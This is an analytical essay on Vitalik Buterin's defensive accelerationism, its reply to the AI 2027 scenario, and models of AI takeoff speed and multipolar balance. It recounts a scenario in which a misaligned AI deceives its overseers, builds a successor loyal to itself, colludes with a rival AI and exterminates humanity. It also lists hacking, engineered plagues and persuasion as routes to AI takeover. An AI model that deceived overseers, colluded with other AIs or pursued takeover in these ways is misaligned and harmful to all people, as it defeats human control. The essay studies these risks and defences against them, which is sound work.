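# Takeoff speed and multipolarity: what defensive accelerationism assumes about superintelligent AI

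## What defensive accelerationism says about superintelligent AI, and what the argument assumes

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is a programme for developing protective technologies faster than harmful ones, and for spreading the protective ones so widely that no single government or company controls them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced the name in *My techno-optimism* (November 2023) and refined the idea in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). Much of the programme concerns pandemics, computer security and misinformation, and would be worth pursuing even if AI never became dangerous. Buterin has also proposed it as part of humanity's protection against an AI far more capable than any person. Critics dispute this use most, because a defence has to exist before the attack comes, and someone other than the attacker has to run it.

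The name is a variation on "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement whose members want technological progress as a whole to speed up. Buterin shares much of their impatience, arguing that delay in medicine causes deaths and that regulators were too slow to approve Covid tests and malaria vaccines. He disagrees with them about direction, because he thinks the pursuit of profit will not by itself select the technologies that make the world safer. He cites the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels, which became cheap because engineers, companies and governments worked on them for decades.

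### What the "d" stands for

The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential. In Buterin's sense, a technology favours offence when it makes it easier to do things to other people that they would want to resist, and it favours defence when it makes resisting easier. Nuclear weapons favour offence, while air filters and vaccines favour defence. Buterin prefers defence partly for a political reason. He argues that when attack is easy, people end up ruled by the strongest or by a permanent protector, while easy defence allows looser and freer forms of government to survive. Mountains protected Switzerland and the near-stateless societies of upland Southeast Asia, while the open Eurasian steppe produced nothing similar.

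Requiring defenses to be decentralized rules out some ways of becoming safe. Universal surveillance might stop attackers, but it would also give enormous power to whoever ran it. Installing a filter in every building, or developing a vaccine whose recipe anyone can check and manufacture, doesn't require trusting anyone with that much power.

"Differential" means that relative speed is what matters, because a defence is of little use if it arrives after the weapon it was meant to stop. Buterin took this idea from effective altruists, who called it "differential technology development", and he describes d/acc as a rebranding of it with more weight on liberal and democratic values.

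It is hard to sort technologies into defensive and offensive ones. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Michael Nielsen, 2023) points out that nuclear powers describe their arsenals as defensive, and that a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine. Buterin accepts that the boundary is blurred but thinks the principle still holds, much as the principle of freedom does despite disputes over taxation. AI software is even harder to classify, because a program that finds security flaws helps attackers if only they have it, but helps defenders if the people who write the code can run it first. For such tools, who has access matters more than what the tool does, which is one reason the defensive and decentralized halves of the programme belong together.

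In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin tested the combination of decentralization, defence and acceleration by removing one element at a time. Decentralized acceleration with no preference for defence might avert a dictatorship, but it leaves everyone exposed if attack is easy, and it offers no good solution to AIs that disempower humans as a whole. Defensive technology under central control fails when the centre is the source of danger. His example is Covid. He thinks government-funded research may have caused the outbreak, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease is airborne. Without acceleration, the approach becomes an attempt to slow technology down, which forgoes large benefits and rewards whoever best hides their cheating.

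### Superintelligence, misalignment and the balance of power

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen even when developers are careful and well-intentioned, because they train modern systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right rather than by programming in goals directly. A system can score well in training and still end up with goals that nobody chose.

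Buterin fears a superintelligence of this kind because of what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Acquiring resources and preventing interference will usually help a system achieve its ultimate goal, whatever that goal is. The Earth is full of resources, and humans can be expected to interfere. He added in 2023 that a superintelligence might leave no survivors, unlike a nuclear war or a pandemic, which would spare some islands of civilization.

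Some proposals would meet this danger by concentrating AI development in a single, carefully governed project, such as a multinational consortium. Buterin objects that people do not trust anyone to run it. He polled his social media followers on whether they would prefer a ten-year delay for everyone or a monopoly on advanced AI with a ten-year head start, and delay won in all nine versions of the question. Nielsen noted that people who follow the founder of a decentralized currency are likely to dislike monopolies. The opposite approach is to aim for a multipolar world, in which several independent actors have comparable AI capabilities and can check one another. Its advocates want to prevent any actor from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Meta has adopted the multipolar idea as corporate philosophy, and its *The Future is for Everyone*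 names "balance of power as the foundation of safety".

In 2023 Buterin doubted that such a balance could last. He had tried to maintain one at Ethereum, where developers keep several competing versions of the network's software so that no single one controls it. The share of the most popular version, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked at it, and he saw the same tendency towards monopoly in many ordinary markets. He expected a balance among AIs to be even harder to maintain, because self-improvement may let the strongest AI pull ahead very quickly. Once AIs surpass humans, he wrote in *My techno-optimism*, "there is no force that can push things back into balance". Nielsen agreed, arguing that information economies tend to be winner-take-all or close to it.

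In the first version of d/acc, Buterin conceded that the defensive technologies he listed did not solve the largest problem, superintelligence. For that, he proposed building AI tools that extend human thinking instead of agents that replace it, then brain-computer interfaces, and eventually merging human and machine minds. He applied the defensive technologies to superintelligence only later.

### Three routes to a takeover

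For Buterin, the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that humanity could build all these good technologies if it had half a century. But if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three more, speeding them up is not enough, and people must also slow the bad ones. In January 2025 he partly accepted this argument. He endorsed legal liability for harm that AI does and, if stronger measures proved necessary, a worldwide capability to pause AI hardware. He saw both as temporary ways to gain time to finish lasting defences, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

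To choose the defences he asked how an AI would go about taking over the world, and gave three answers.

A superintelligent AI might hack the world's computers, and his answer to this was cyber-defence. Programmers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that code meets its specification. They can also isolate programs from one another, so that a flaw in one does not expose the rest, and put the most sensitive functions on separate, hardened chips.

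A superintelligent AI might release an engineered plague. Defensive accelerationism's answer is bio-defence, which Buterin illustrated with a story set in 2042. Scientists sequence a new virus, and a day later software updates let pocket air testers detect it. Open-source instructions for a vaccine are due within weeks. Most people do nothing special. Heavy air filtering has already cut transmission so much that if about 60% of people wear a mask after a warning and stay home after a positive test, each case leads to less than one new case and the outbreak dies out. This design is useful because most of the protection works before anyone notices the attack.

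A superintelligent AI might also persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other. Buterin uses the term info-defence for protecting people from this kind of manipulation. Attackers are harder to agree on here than in cyber-defence, because a misleading claim has sincere defenders, while everyone recognizes a thief emptying a digital wallet. Buterin's models for info-defence are Community Notes, the system on the social network X that displays a correction only when users from across the political spectrum approve of it, and prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen.

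The January 2025 list does not include open military force. Buterin had included physical defence as one of the spheres of d/acc in 2023, mostly as resilient infrastructure and supply chains, but he did not connect it to a way AI might attack until he was responding to a detailed takeover scenario.

### The race ending

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It has two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race", and nearly everyone dies in the race ending. They said they were trying to predict accurately, not to recommend what should happen.

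The scenario begins with a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and it puts hundreds of thousands of copies to work on AI research. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at that research than any human. About 300,000 copies run at roughly fifty times human thinking speed and make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at hard tasks but rewarded honesty only where researchers could check it. It cares about succeeding and advancing AI research, and treats its rules as an annoyance.

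Researchers find suspicious evidence and someone leaks their memo, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. A joint committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve it. Over 2028, Agent-5 gains almost complete control of OpenBrain's computers and the confidence of senior officials by giving excellent advice and lobbying well. The United States and China both give their AIs special economic zones full of robot factories, and both countries build up their arms. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace based on a shared replacement, Consensus-1. It is a compromise between two misaligned AIs, though humans believe it will serve both nations, and it has no rival. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its expansion, Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly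 spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone and triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill the survivors.

Kokotajlo has said that he and his co-authors do not expect events to move quite so fast, and that they said so in a footnote that few readers absorbed. The dates matter less here than the speed and the number of leading AIs. The scenario allows nine months, March to December 2027, to get from a superhuman programmer to a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. It has two leading AIs. In the summary in *Introducing AI 2027*, China steals the leading American model and "maintains near-parity". The two nearly equal AIs reach an agreement with each other, and humanity loses to them.

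### Buterin's reply

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Buterin objected to how the scenario distributes capabilities. In his reading, the leading AI becomes godlike while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly where they were. Yet the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and even the uploading of human minds. He argued that people with that medicine would not still be breathing unfiltered air, undefended against a plague, and he proposed asking what happens when both sides have superhuman AI. He set aside the scenario's dates, which other critics had mostly attacked, and the question of whether superintelligence is dangerous by default.

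Buterin offered rough numbers for biology. He supposed that better air could cut transmission fourfold, that telling people within hours that they are infected could cut it threefold, and that a modest boost to the immune defences of the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, within his stated range of ten to twenty, and he concluded that even measles would stop spreading. Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune; below one, an outbreak shrinks. The usual textbook estimate for measles is 12 to 18, so the margin is small: an 18-fold cut only just contains it at the upper end, and a tenfold cut is not enough even at the lower end. The multiplication also assumes that each measure keeps its full effect when the others are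 in place. Still, Buterin regarded the figures as far below what is physically possible, and real-time sequencing of viruses in the environment would in any case make it much harder for a weapon to spread undetected.

He admitted that deploying all this on a short timeline looks unrealistic in today's world. But he argued that, at the pace the scenario assumes, if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can surely fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

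Buterin made a similar argument about hacking. Most security professionals think that attackers will always find a way in, and he acknowledged that he is more optimistic than they are. In the short term, a superhuman bug-finder would do great damage if only the attacker had it. But if such tools are openly available, software developers will run them before release and find the flaws first. He supported this with a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey compiled by an AI research tool, which is weak evidence for so large a claim. As a fallback, he argued that if a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed cannot write code without security holes, then superintelligence is less powerful than the people predicting it suppose. This shows that secure code would be possible in a world with such copies, but whether anyone gets it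 depends on whom the copies work for.

He recommended countering persuasion with a less uniform media landscape and with personal AI systems that run on their owner's device and act in the owner's interest. He thought everyone facing a superhuman persuader should have a "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer" to help them. He doubted that the whole public could have one in time, but thought that equipping politicians, civil servants and key company staff might be enough.

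Buterin listed three preconditions for the countermeasures. Local authorities must run physical security, including protection against drones, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's defences and switch them off at once. It must also not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thought the first "could go both ways" and that pessimists give up on the other two too soon.

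He concluded that people can influence whether the leading AI can easily eliminate everyone else, by making the world less vulnerable and keeping AI capabilities spread out. He therefore distrusts plans to build one well-behaved AI that wins the race, since they remove the countermeasures humanity would need if the winner turned out to be misaligned. In 2023, by contrast, he thought a balance among superintelligent AIs would probably collapse, and he has not explained what would now keep it stable. He acknowledged that defence is "unrealistic precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead" while nobody else keeps up even somewhat.

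### The four premises

Buterin does not set his argument out in steps, and he calls it speculative. Reconstructed, it needs four premises:

1. Defence can hold when the defender's AI is close in capability to the attacker's.
2. There is time to build the defences and to put them into wide use.
3. Some defenders stay close to the frontier of AI capability.
4. Some of those defenders' AIs are neither misaligned nor allied with the attacker.

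If all four assumptions are true, a misaligned superintelligence cannot easily overpower the world. The argument fails if any one of them is false, though a partial defence might still deter an attack.

Buterin states, or nearly states, the premise about near-equal AIs in his remarks on the second-strongest AI and the slightly weaker analyzer, but he never says how close in capability the AIs must be. "Slightly less" superintelligent describes a ratio of capabilities, whereas people who discuss the AI race usually measure a lead in months. How large a capability gap a given lead produces depends on how fast AI is improving. When progress is slow, a rival six months behind is nearly as capable as the leader, but in the autumn of the scenario, when each week brings a year's worth of algorithmic progress, the same rival is far less capable.

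Buterin also acknowledges that the argument needs time. His own timelines run past 2027, and he says his arguments become more compelling as timelines lengthen. Timelines concern when a given level of AI will arrive. This is separate from takeoff speed, which is how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. Human-level AI could arrive as late as 2045 and still leave only nine months to respond to what followed. Buterin discusses timelines at some length but says very little about takeoff. He relies instead on the idea that fast AI progress will also speed up deployment, which helps only if the AI doing the deploying belongs to the defenders.

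Buterin's essay treats the premise that some defenders keep pace as a condition and a policy goal. He argues that spreading technology to maintain a balance of power becomes important, but not that the balance will hold. Recent history gives the premise some support. AI Futures revisited its original scenario in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which observed that a few companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026 and gave OpenBrain two strong competitors only one month behind. But this describes the field before any takeoff, and Buterin worried in 2023 that self-improvement could let the strongest AI pull ahead of the others during one.

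The one premise Buterin leaves unstated is that the defenders' own AIs will be loyal to them. His phrase about AI that is loyal to its user implies it, as does, in part, his precondition that local authorities not be puppets, but he doesn't explain where the loyal systems would come from. Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposts the whole essay on the forum LessWrong with Kokotajlo's comments. The highest-voted of these responds to the phrase about loyalty by saying that in the race ending "humanity never figures out how to make AIs loyal to anyone". Kokotajlo allowed that a small laboratory might eventually build a trustworthy system of human-level ability, but said it would come too late and the leading AIs might sabotage it.

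Kokotajlo also denied the contradiction on which Buterin's essay rests. He said the scenario's medical advances come almost entirely from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs and their offshoots, which all work towards misaligned ends. Such systems could develop a cure for cancer but not the wearable device that protects its owner from engineered viruses. Abram Demski argued similarly in a comment under Kokotajlo's post that defensive technology in this world comes from AI, and that the best AIs have formed a coalition. Demski thought Buterin's picture would work only if the future were far more multipolar than the scenario projects. Even hundreds of leading companies might not be enough, since they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

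This reply seems right about the scenario, and it shifts the disagreement from whether capabilities keep pace to who controls them. In the scenario, capabilities advance almost everywhere and no humans control them, whereas Buterin describes one side advancing while the other stands still. DeepCent's AI is close to the frontier, as the premise about keeping pace requires, but it makes a deal with its American counterpart against the humans. More competitors would help only if some of their systems had different aims from the rest. *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (Buterin, 2026) later came closer to this concern, criticizing a vision of vast data centres that are copies of one another and probably all run the same thing. Buterin was objecting to the homogenized automation that large AI companies promise, not discussing collusion among superintelligences, but the remedy he favours, more variety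 among AI systems, is relevant to both.

Premise 1 is open to challenge too. Nielsen raised the possibility of "recipes for ruin", technologies that are trivially easy to make and able to destroy civilization, which humanity escapes today only because nobody knows them. A defender as capable as the attacker might still lose against such a technology, and Nielsen thought that d/acc had no answer to it. Demski doubted that refuting bioweapons, hacking and persuasion one by one shows much, because a superintelligence would probably find a method better than any on the list. Kokotajlo added that a country could survive a first strike and still lose the war that follows. A power grid that resists superhuman hackers would not be enough for France if it then had to defeat an army of robots from the world's two largest economies.

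Yet Kokotajlo also granted much of the premise. He wrote that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy of attack, and that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could prepare and deploy the countermeasures quickly enough. He doubted that such a rival would exist and be close enough behind. If we grant premise 1 in full for the sake of argument, we can test the points on which the two sides most clearly disagree: whether defenders would have time, whether any of them would stay near the frontier while AI was improving fastest, and whether the AIs working for them would really be on their side.

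## Takeoff speed, timelines and the growth of a lead

People debating whether defenders could keep up with a powerful AI often conflate timelines, takeoff speed, and whether AI will improve in large jumps. Continuous progress, meaning progress without such jumps, can be slow or fast.

A long timeline gives defenders years to prepare before a dangerous system exists, and a slow takeoff gives them time to respond after it appears. If progress is continuous, weaker systems come first, so defenders can learn from a milder form of the threat.

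Buterin's own timelines are very wide. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, he put some weight on AI being five years away, some on fifty and some on five hundred. He argued that even if it is only five years away, work on defences that take longer shows people who want more time what they would use it for.

### How long a takeoff lasts

The usual terms for takeoff speed come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Takeoff is the period between human-level AI and superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Bostrom classes a takeoff as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* says he thought a slow takeoff would be reasonably safe, because people would have time to coordinate and to solve the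 problem of aligning AI. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* notes that a fast takeoff was his main reason for expecting a single AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

On this scale, a takeoff of nine months, as in *AI 2027*, and one of nine years are both moderate, but nine years would leave much more time to install filters in buildings.

Bostrom also offered a simple model, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, sets out as an equation:

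Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort people and machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise after human-level AI, first because success would attract money and then because the AI would do more of the work. He used the term "crossover" for the point where the AI does most of it. He expected recalcitrance to stay level or fall, since a project can buy more hardware and an AI can quickly read what civilization has written. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

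The guide includes a sceptical reply that developers would probably use extra hardware and the contents of the internet on the way to human level, and that they can gain from these only once. Developers already train leading models on vast quantities of online text and enormous clusters of chips, which supports this objection. The crossover is also hard to reach. Suppose Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching. Making the search engine 10% faster would then save only 0.05% of their working time, which would barely speed up the next improvement. AI research might escape this limit if AI systems did most of it. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes this feedback loop among others.

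### A late arrival and a fast takeoff

Long timelines do not guarantee a slow takeoff. Bostrom considered the case in which researchers have everything they need except one key insight. If they found it in 2070, progress would be disappointing for decades, but a system could then improve very quickly because all its other parts were ready.

Waiting could make the takeoff faster. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people had fast computers they did not know how to use for thinking, so whoever solved the software problem could produce a sudden leap. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. A brain cell fires perhaps a hundred times a second, whereas the processors of the time ran at two billion cycles a second. If chips keep improving while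 the software problem stays unsolved, each decade of delay makes the possible leap larger.

This case shows only that a fast takeoff after a long wait is possible. A commenter in the reading group pointed out that one missing insight rarely transforms a technology on a large scale, and that Bostrom gave no reason to expect AI to be an exception.

### Christiano's measure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. This definition does not require anyone to decide when AI has reached human level.

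"Slow" is a relative term. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, while the world economy now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double. A takeoff lasting several years could count as slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slow takeoff is more likely. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. An AI slightly less capable than an incredibly capable one would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. In the shorter *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before powerful AI exists, since he expected weaker systems to have radically changed the world by then.

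If Christiano is right, defenders get powerful tools before the most dangerous system appears, and a rival with a slightly worse AI is not helpless against the leader. The second benefit depends on the gap between their AIs staying small.

He also described slow takeoff as meaning that AI has a larger impact, sooner. In 2021 Yudkowsky objected that this comparison assumes superintelligence becomes reachable on the same date either way, when that date depends on how AI capabilities scale. On the graph Yudkowsky thought correct, the slow curve starts rising shortly before the fast one peaks, and peaks later. Inferring an early arrival from a gradual takeoff requires a separate assumption about timelines.

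### Smooth progress can be fast

The word "slow" has caused further confusion because many people use it to mean "smooth". *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that a smooth takeoff could take less calendar time than an abrupt one, and tentatively predicts that it would on average.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output, because total output then rises from two to four times human output.

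Four years before that year begins, AI output is 1/81 of human output. If human output stays flat, the whole economy grows by a factor of 1.98 over those four years, just short of a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast under Christiano's test. If human output instead grows by 3% a year while AI output follows the same smooth curve, the factor is about 2.2 and the takeoff counts as slow.

The case depends on perfect substitution, which real economies may not allow. But it shows why economic statistics could give defenders little warning, since AI can go from about 1% of human output to matching it in four years without any jump.

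### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a single winner

How quickly AI improves is a separate question from how many actors share in the improvement. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about the number of actors. Yudkowsky saw a more than 10% chance that one AI project would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1%.

Yudkowsky called such an event "foom". He had several reasons to expect one and thought any of them might be enough. Computers were improving exponentially while humans did the research, and he thought it would be strange if the rate stayed the same once the improving computers took over that research. Human and chimpanzee brains are similar in design, yet humans are far more powerful, which suggested to him that small changes near the human level can bring large gains. An AI could also multiply its resources by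 taking over poorly defended computers. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile, where the physics stays the same but the reaction sustains itself above a certain size.

Hanson answered with the case of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. They had a large head start on a technology that could improve itself, but by the early 1970s they had lost most of their funding. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that it takes a large community of builders and users to accumulate the small ones.

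He drew a similar lesson from the arrival of humans, farming and industry, the last three events that sharply raised the world's growth rate. Each spread its gains more equally than the one before, which he attributed to better ways of sharing innovations. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sums up his picture as a chain of inventions, from gears to steam engines to railways, each of which gives many people something to build on.

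Three events are a small sample, and Hanson himself described them as useful but weak evidence. Since 2008, the leading AI systems have come from large, well-funded organizations rather than a small project in a basement, which supports him on one point. This does not settle what would happen among those organizations if AI began to do their research.

Hanson was sceptical that there would be a single winner, but he still expected fast growth. He guessed that an economy run by machine intelligence would double every week to every month. Yudkowsky wrote that even a takeoff lasting two years would support his argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

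### Buterin's three cases

Buterin discussed "polytheistic AI" with 80,000 Hours, his term for a world in which every country, and perhaps every company and person, has its own powerful AI. He said that any political theory based on human experience so far would imply that this was better than one central AI. But, as in 2023, he doubted that it could last. He worried that competitors would not stay close together, and he now attributed this to the shape of growth.

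If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, so an AI twice as capable as its rival remains twice as capable. If growth is faster than exponential, even a small lead grows in relative terms. In the worst case, progress comes as a sudden step, such as the invention of nanotechnology, an algorithmic improvement, or a discovery that multiplies computing power by a hundred. Whoever made the breakthrough first could immediately use it to find the other improvements before anyone else, and then take over. Buterin asked whether, in such an unpredictable environment, there would really be "horses that roughly stay within sight of each other", and inferred that a balance among many AIs could easily be very unstable.

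The exponential case is reassuring only if everyone grows at the same rate. If two AIs start out equal, but one doubles its capability every five months and the other every six, the first will be four times as capable after five years. Buterin did not mention a more hopeful case, in which each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Growth can then be slower than exponential, in which case the ratio between rivals shrinks. For example, two rivals that start at 1.0 and 0.9 and each gain one unit a year reach 11.0 and 10.9 after ten years.

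### Turning a time gap into a ratio

If two rivals follow the same exponential path and one is some months behind, the leader's capability is 2^(g/d) times the follower's, where g is the time gap between them and d is the doubling time.

| Capability doubles every | Ratio with a one-month gap | Ratio with a six-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.4 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 8 |
| 1 month | 2 | 64 |
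| 1 week | about 20 | about 67 million |

If growth speeds up from yearly to monthly doubling, a leader six months ahead can go from 1.4 times its rival's level to 64 times, even though its lead is still six months. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. If OpenBrain's autumn pace lasted for two months, that gap would equal nearly nine years of algorithmic progress at the ordinary rate.

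The second example lets growth accelerate. Let each rival's capability, A, grow in proportion to its own square:

dA/dt = A²

An AI that is twice as capable therefore improves four times as fast in absolute terms and twice as fast relative to its current capability. If it starts at capability A₀, its capability at time t is A₀ / (1 − A₀t). In this example, the leader starts at 1.0 and the rival at 0.9, in arbitrary units.

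| Time | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 |

In this example, the rival reaches every level 0.11 time units after the leader. The ratio hardly changes for the first half of the period, then rises steeply but without a jump. Anyone who checked the race halfway through would see two close competitors and might reasonably conclude that the balance was stable. A close race before takeoff is therefore weak evidence that the race will stay close during takeoff.

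### What the arithmetic leaves out

In the second example the leader's capability becomes infinite at time 1, which is impossible for a real system. Hanson had objected to this kind of mathematics in the debate. He argued that equations will naturally suggest growth to infinity if someone picks two factors that speed each other up and leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns. Yudkowsky did not claim that real growth would follow such an equation. He thought that bottlenecks and lucky discoveries made the course of a takeoff impossible to calculate, and that physical limits exist but are probably far above the human level.

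A lead is temporary if capability has a limit that the rival can also reach. Suppose that capability in the example cannot rise above 100. The leader reaches that limit at time 0.99 and the rival at 1.10, after which they are equal again. How much the lead matters then depends on whether the leader can turn it into lasting control before the rival catches up.

The equations also leave out what rivals learn from each other. In practice, rivals hire one another's staff, read published research and copy successful products. Hanson listed leaks of information and shared technical standards among the things that keep competitors close. Yudkowsky accepted the list, but added that rivals share less when each hopes to win a decisive prize first, and that it matters how quickly a competitor can use its output to make further progress.

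Theft can close a gap faster than imitation, as when China steals the leading American model in *AI 2027*. But the leader keeps improving after the theft. If capability doubles monthly and the thief needs two months to put the stolen copy to work, the leader will by then be four times as capable as the copy. Theft can also favour the leader. Yudkowsky noted that an AI that seized the internet's poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs.

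It is also unclear what a ratio of capabilities would mean in a conflict. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked what makes one computer twice as intelligent as another. A machine with twice the processing power can compute twice as many square roots in the same time, but each doubling may extend its weather forecasts by only a fixed number of days. In that case, a 64-fold advantage in processing power would extend them by six times that number. Yudkowsky's comparison of brains suggests that an advantage can also be larger than the ratio implies, since a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees are no match for one human.

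Defences also differ in how much their performance depends on the attacker's intelligence. An air filter catches about the same share of airborne particles however intelligent the designer of the virus was, although a more capable designer might find a route that avoids the air. But a modest advantage in persuasion could be enough to get an attacker past a guard who decides whom to let into the laboratory.

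## A software-only intelligence explosion

Faster-than-exponential progress would widen a small lead. The main reason to expect it is that a software-only intelligence explosion is possible, in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI improves its own algorithms, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. A company could do this in the data centres it already has.

### How the loop works

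The loop starts when AI can do much of AI research, including proposing changes to training methods, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. A successful change raises software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI does with a given amount of computing power, or "compute". The company can then run more copies of its AI, or train a more capable one, without buying more hardware, and use them to look for the next improvement.

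Software efficiency was rising quickly even when humans did nearly all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms reduced the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. AI has begun to contribute as well. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose improvements shortened the training of language models by 1%.

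In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues argue that progress could instead slow down, even if AI did all AI research, because improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of one-time gains: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Each improvement enlarges the AI workforce but makes the next improvement harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

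### Why the threshold is r = 1

The returns to software research, r, measure the balance between these two effects. The value of r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all research done so far) doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative input doubles efficiency twice, making it four times as high.

Suppose that AI does all the research, that r stays constant, and that the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency because the chips are fixed. To double efficiency, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it. But the workforce is now twice as large, so the time needed changes by the ratio of the two:

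time for the next doubling / time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, efficiency continues to rise, but each doubling takes longer than the last and the explosion fizzles out.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months. Six doublings make software 64 times as efficient.

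| r | Length of the six doublings, in months | Time for a 64-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0, 2.8, 2.0, 1.4, 1.0, 0.7 | about 12 months |
| 1 | 4.0 each | 24 months |
| 0.7 | 4.0, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8, 13.1, 17.7 | about 57 months |

At r = 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that the formula gives infinite efficiency in less than 14 months. Real software would reach some limit first, and r would probably fall as it approached that limit. In the example of two rivals whose growth followed dA/dt = A², r is infinite because ideas never become harder to find. With a finite r above 1, the ratio between two such rivals still widens, but more slowly.

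The rule also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, but in practice some will duplicate each other's efforts. Economists represent this with an exponent, λ, between 0 and 1, so that doubling the workforce multiplies useful research by 2^λ. The time factor then becomes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). Here r compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort before the loss from duplication. The threshold is still r = 1, but acceleration above it is weaker. If λ is 0.5 and r is 2, a 64-fold gain takes about 16 months instead of 12.

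### Estimating r from past progress

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this parameter in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which the research organization Forethought published in March 2025. Davidson and Thomas Houlden followed it in August with *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* Both start from the point where AI has fully automated AI research, and both use a standard model of economic growth that treats research effort as a single quantity. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs gives an estimate of r. If efficiency and inputs both triple every year, r is 1.

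Historical data come from a period when humans did the research, so they can show how much progress a given increase in effort produced, but not what happens when AI does the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson among those who found that past software progress would not have accelerated if the research effort had stayed constant. An explosion would therefore require AI to increase that effort.

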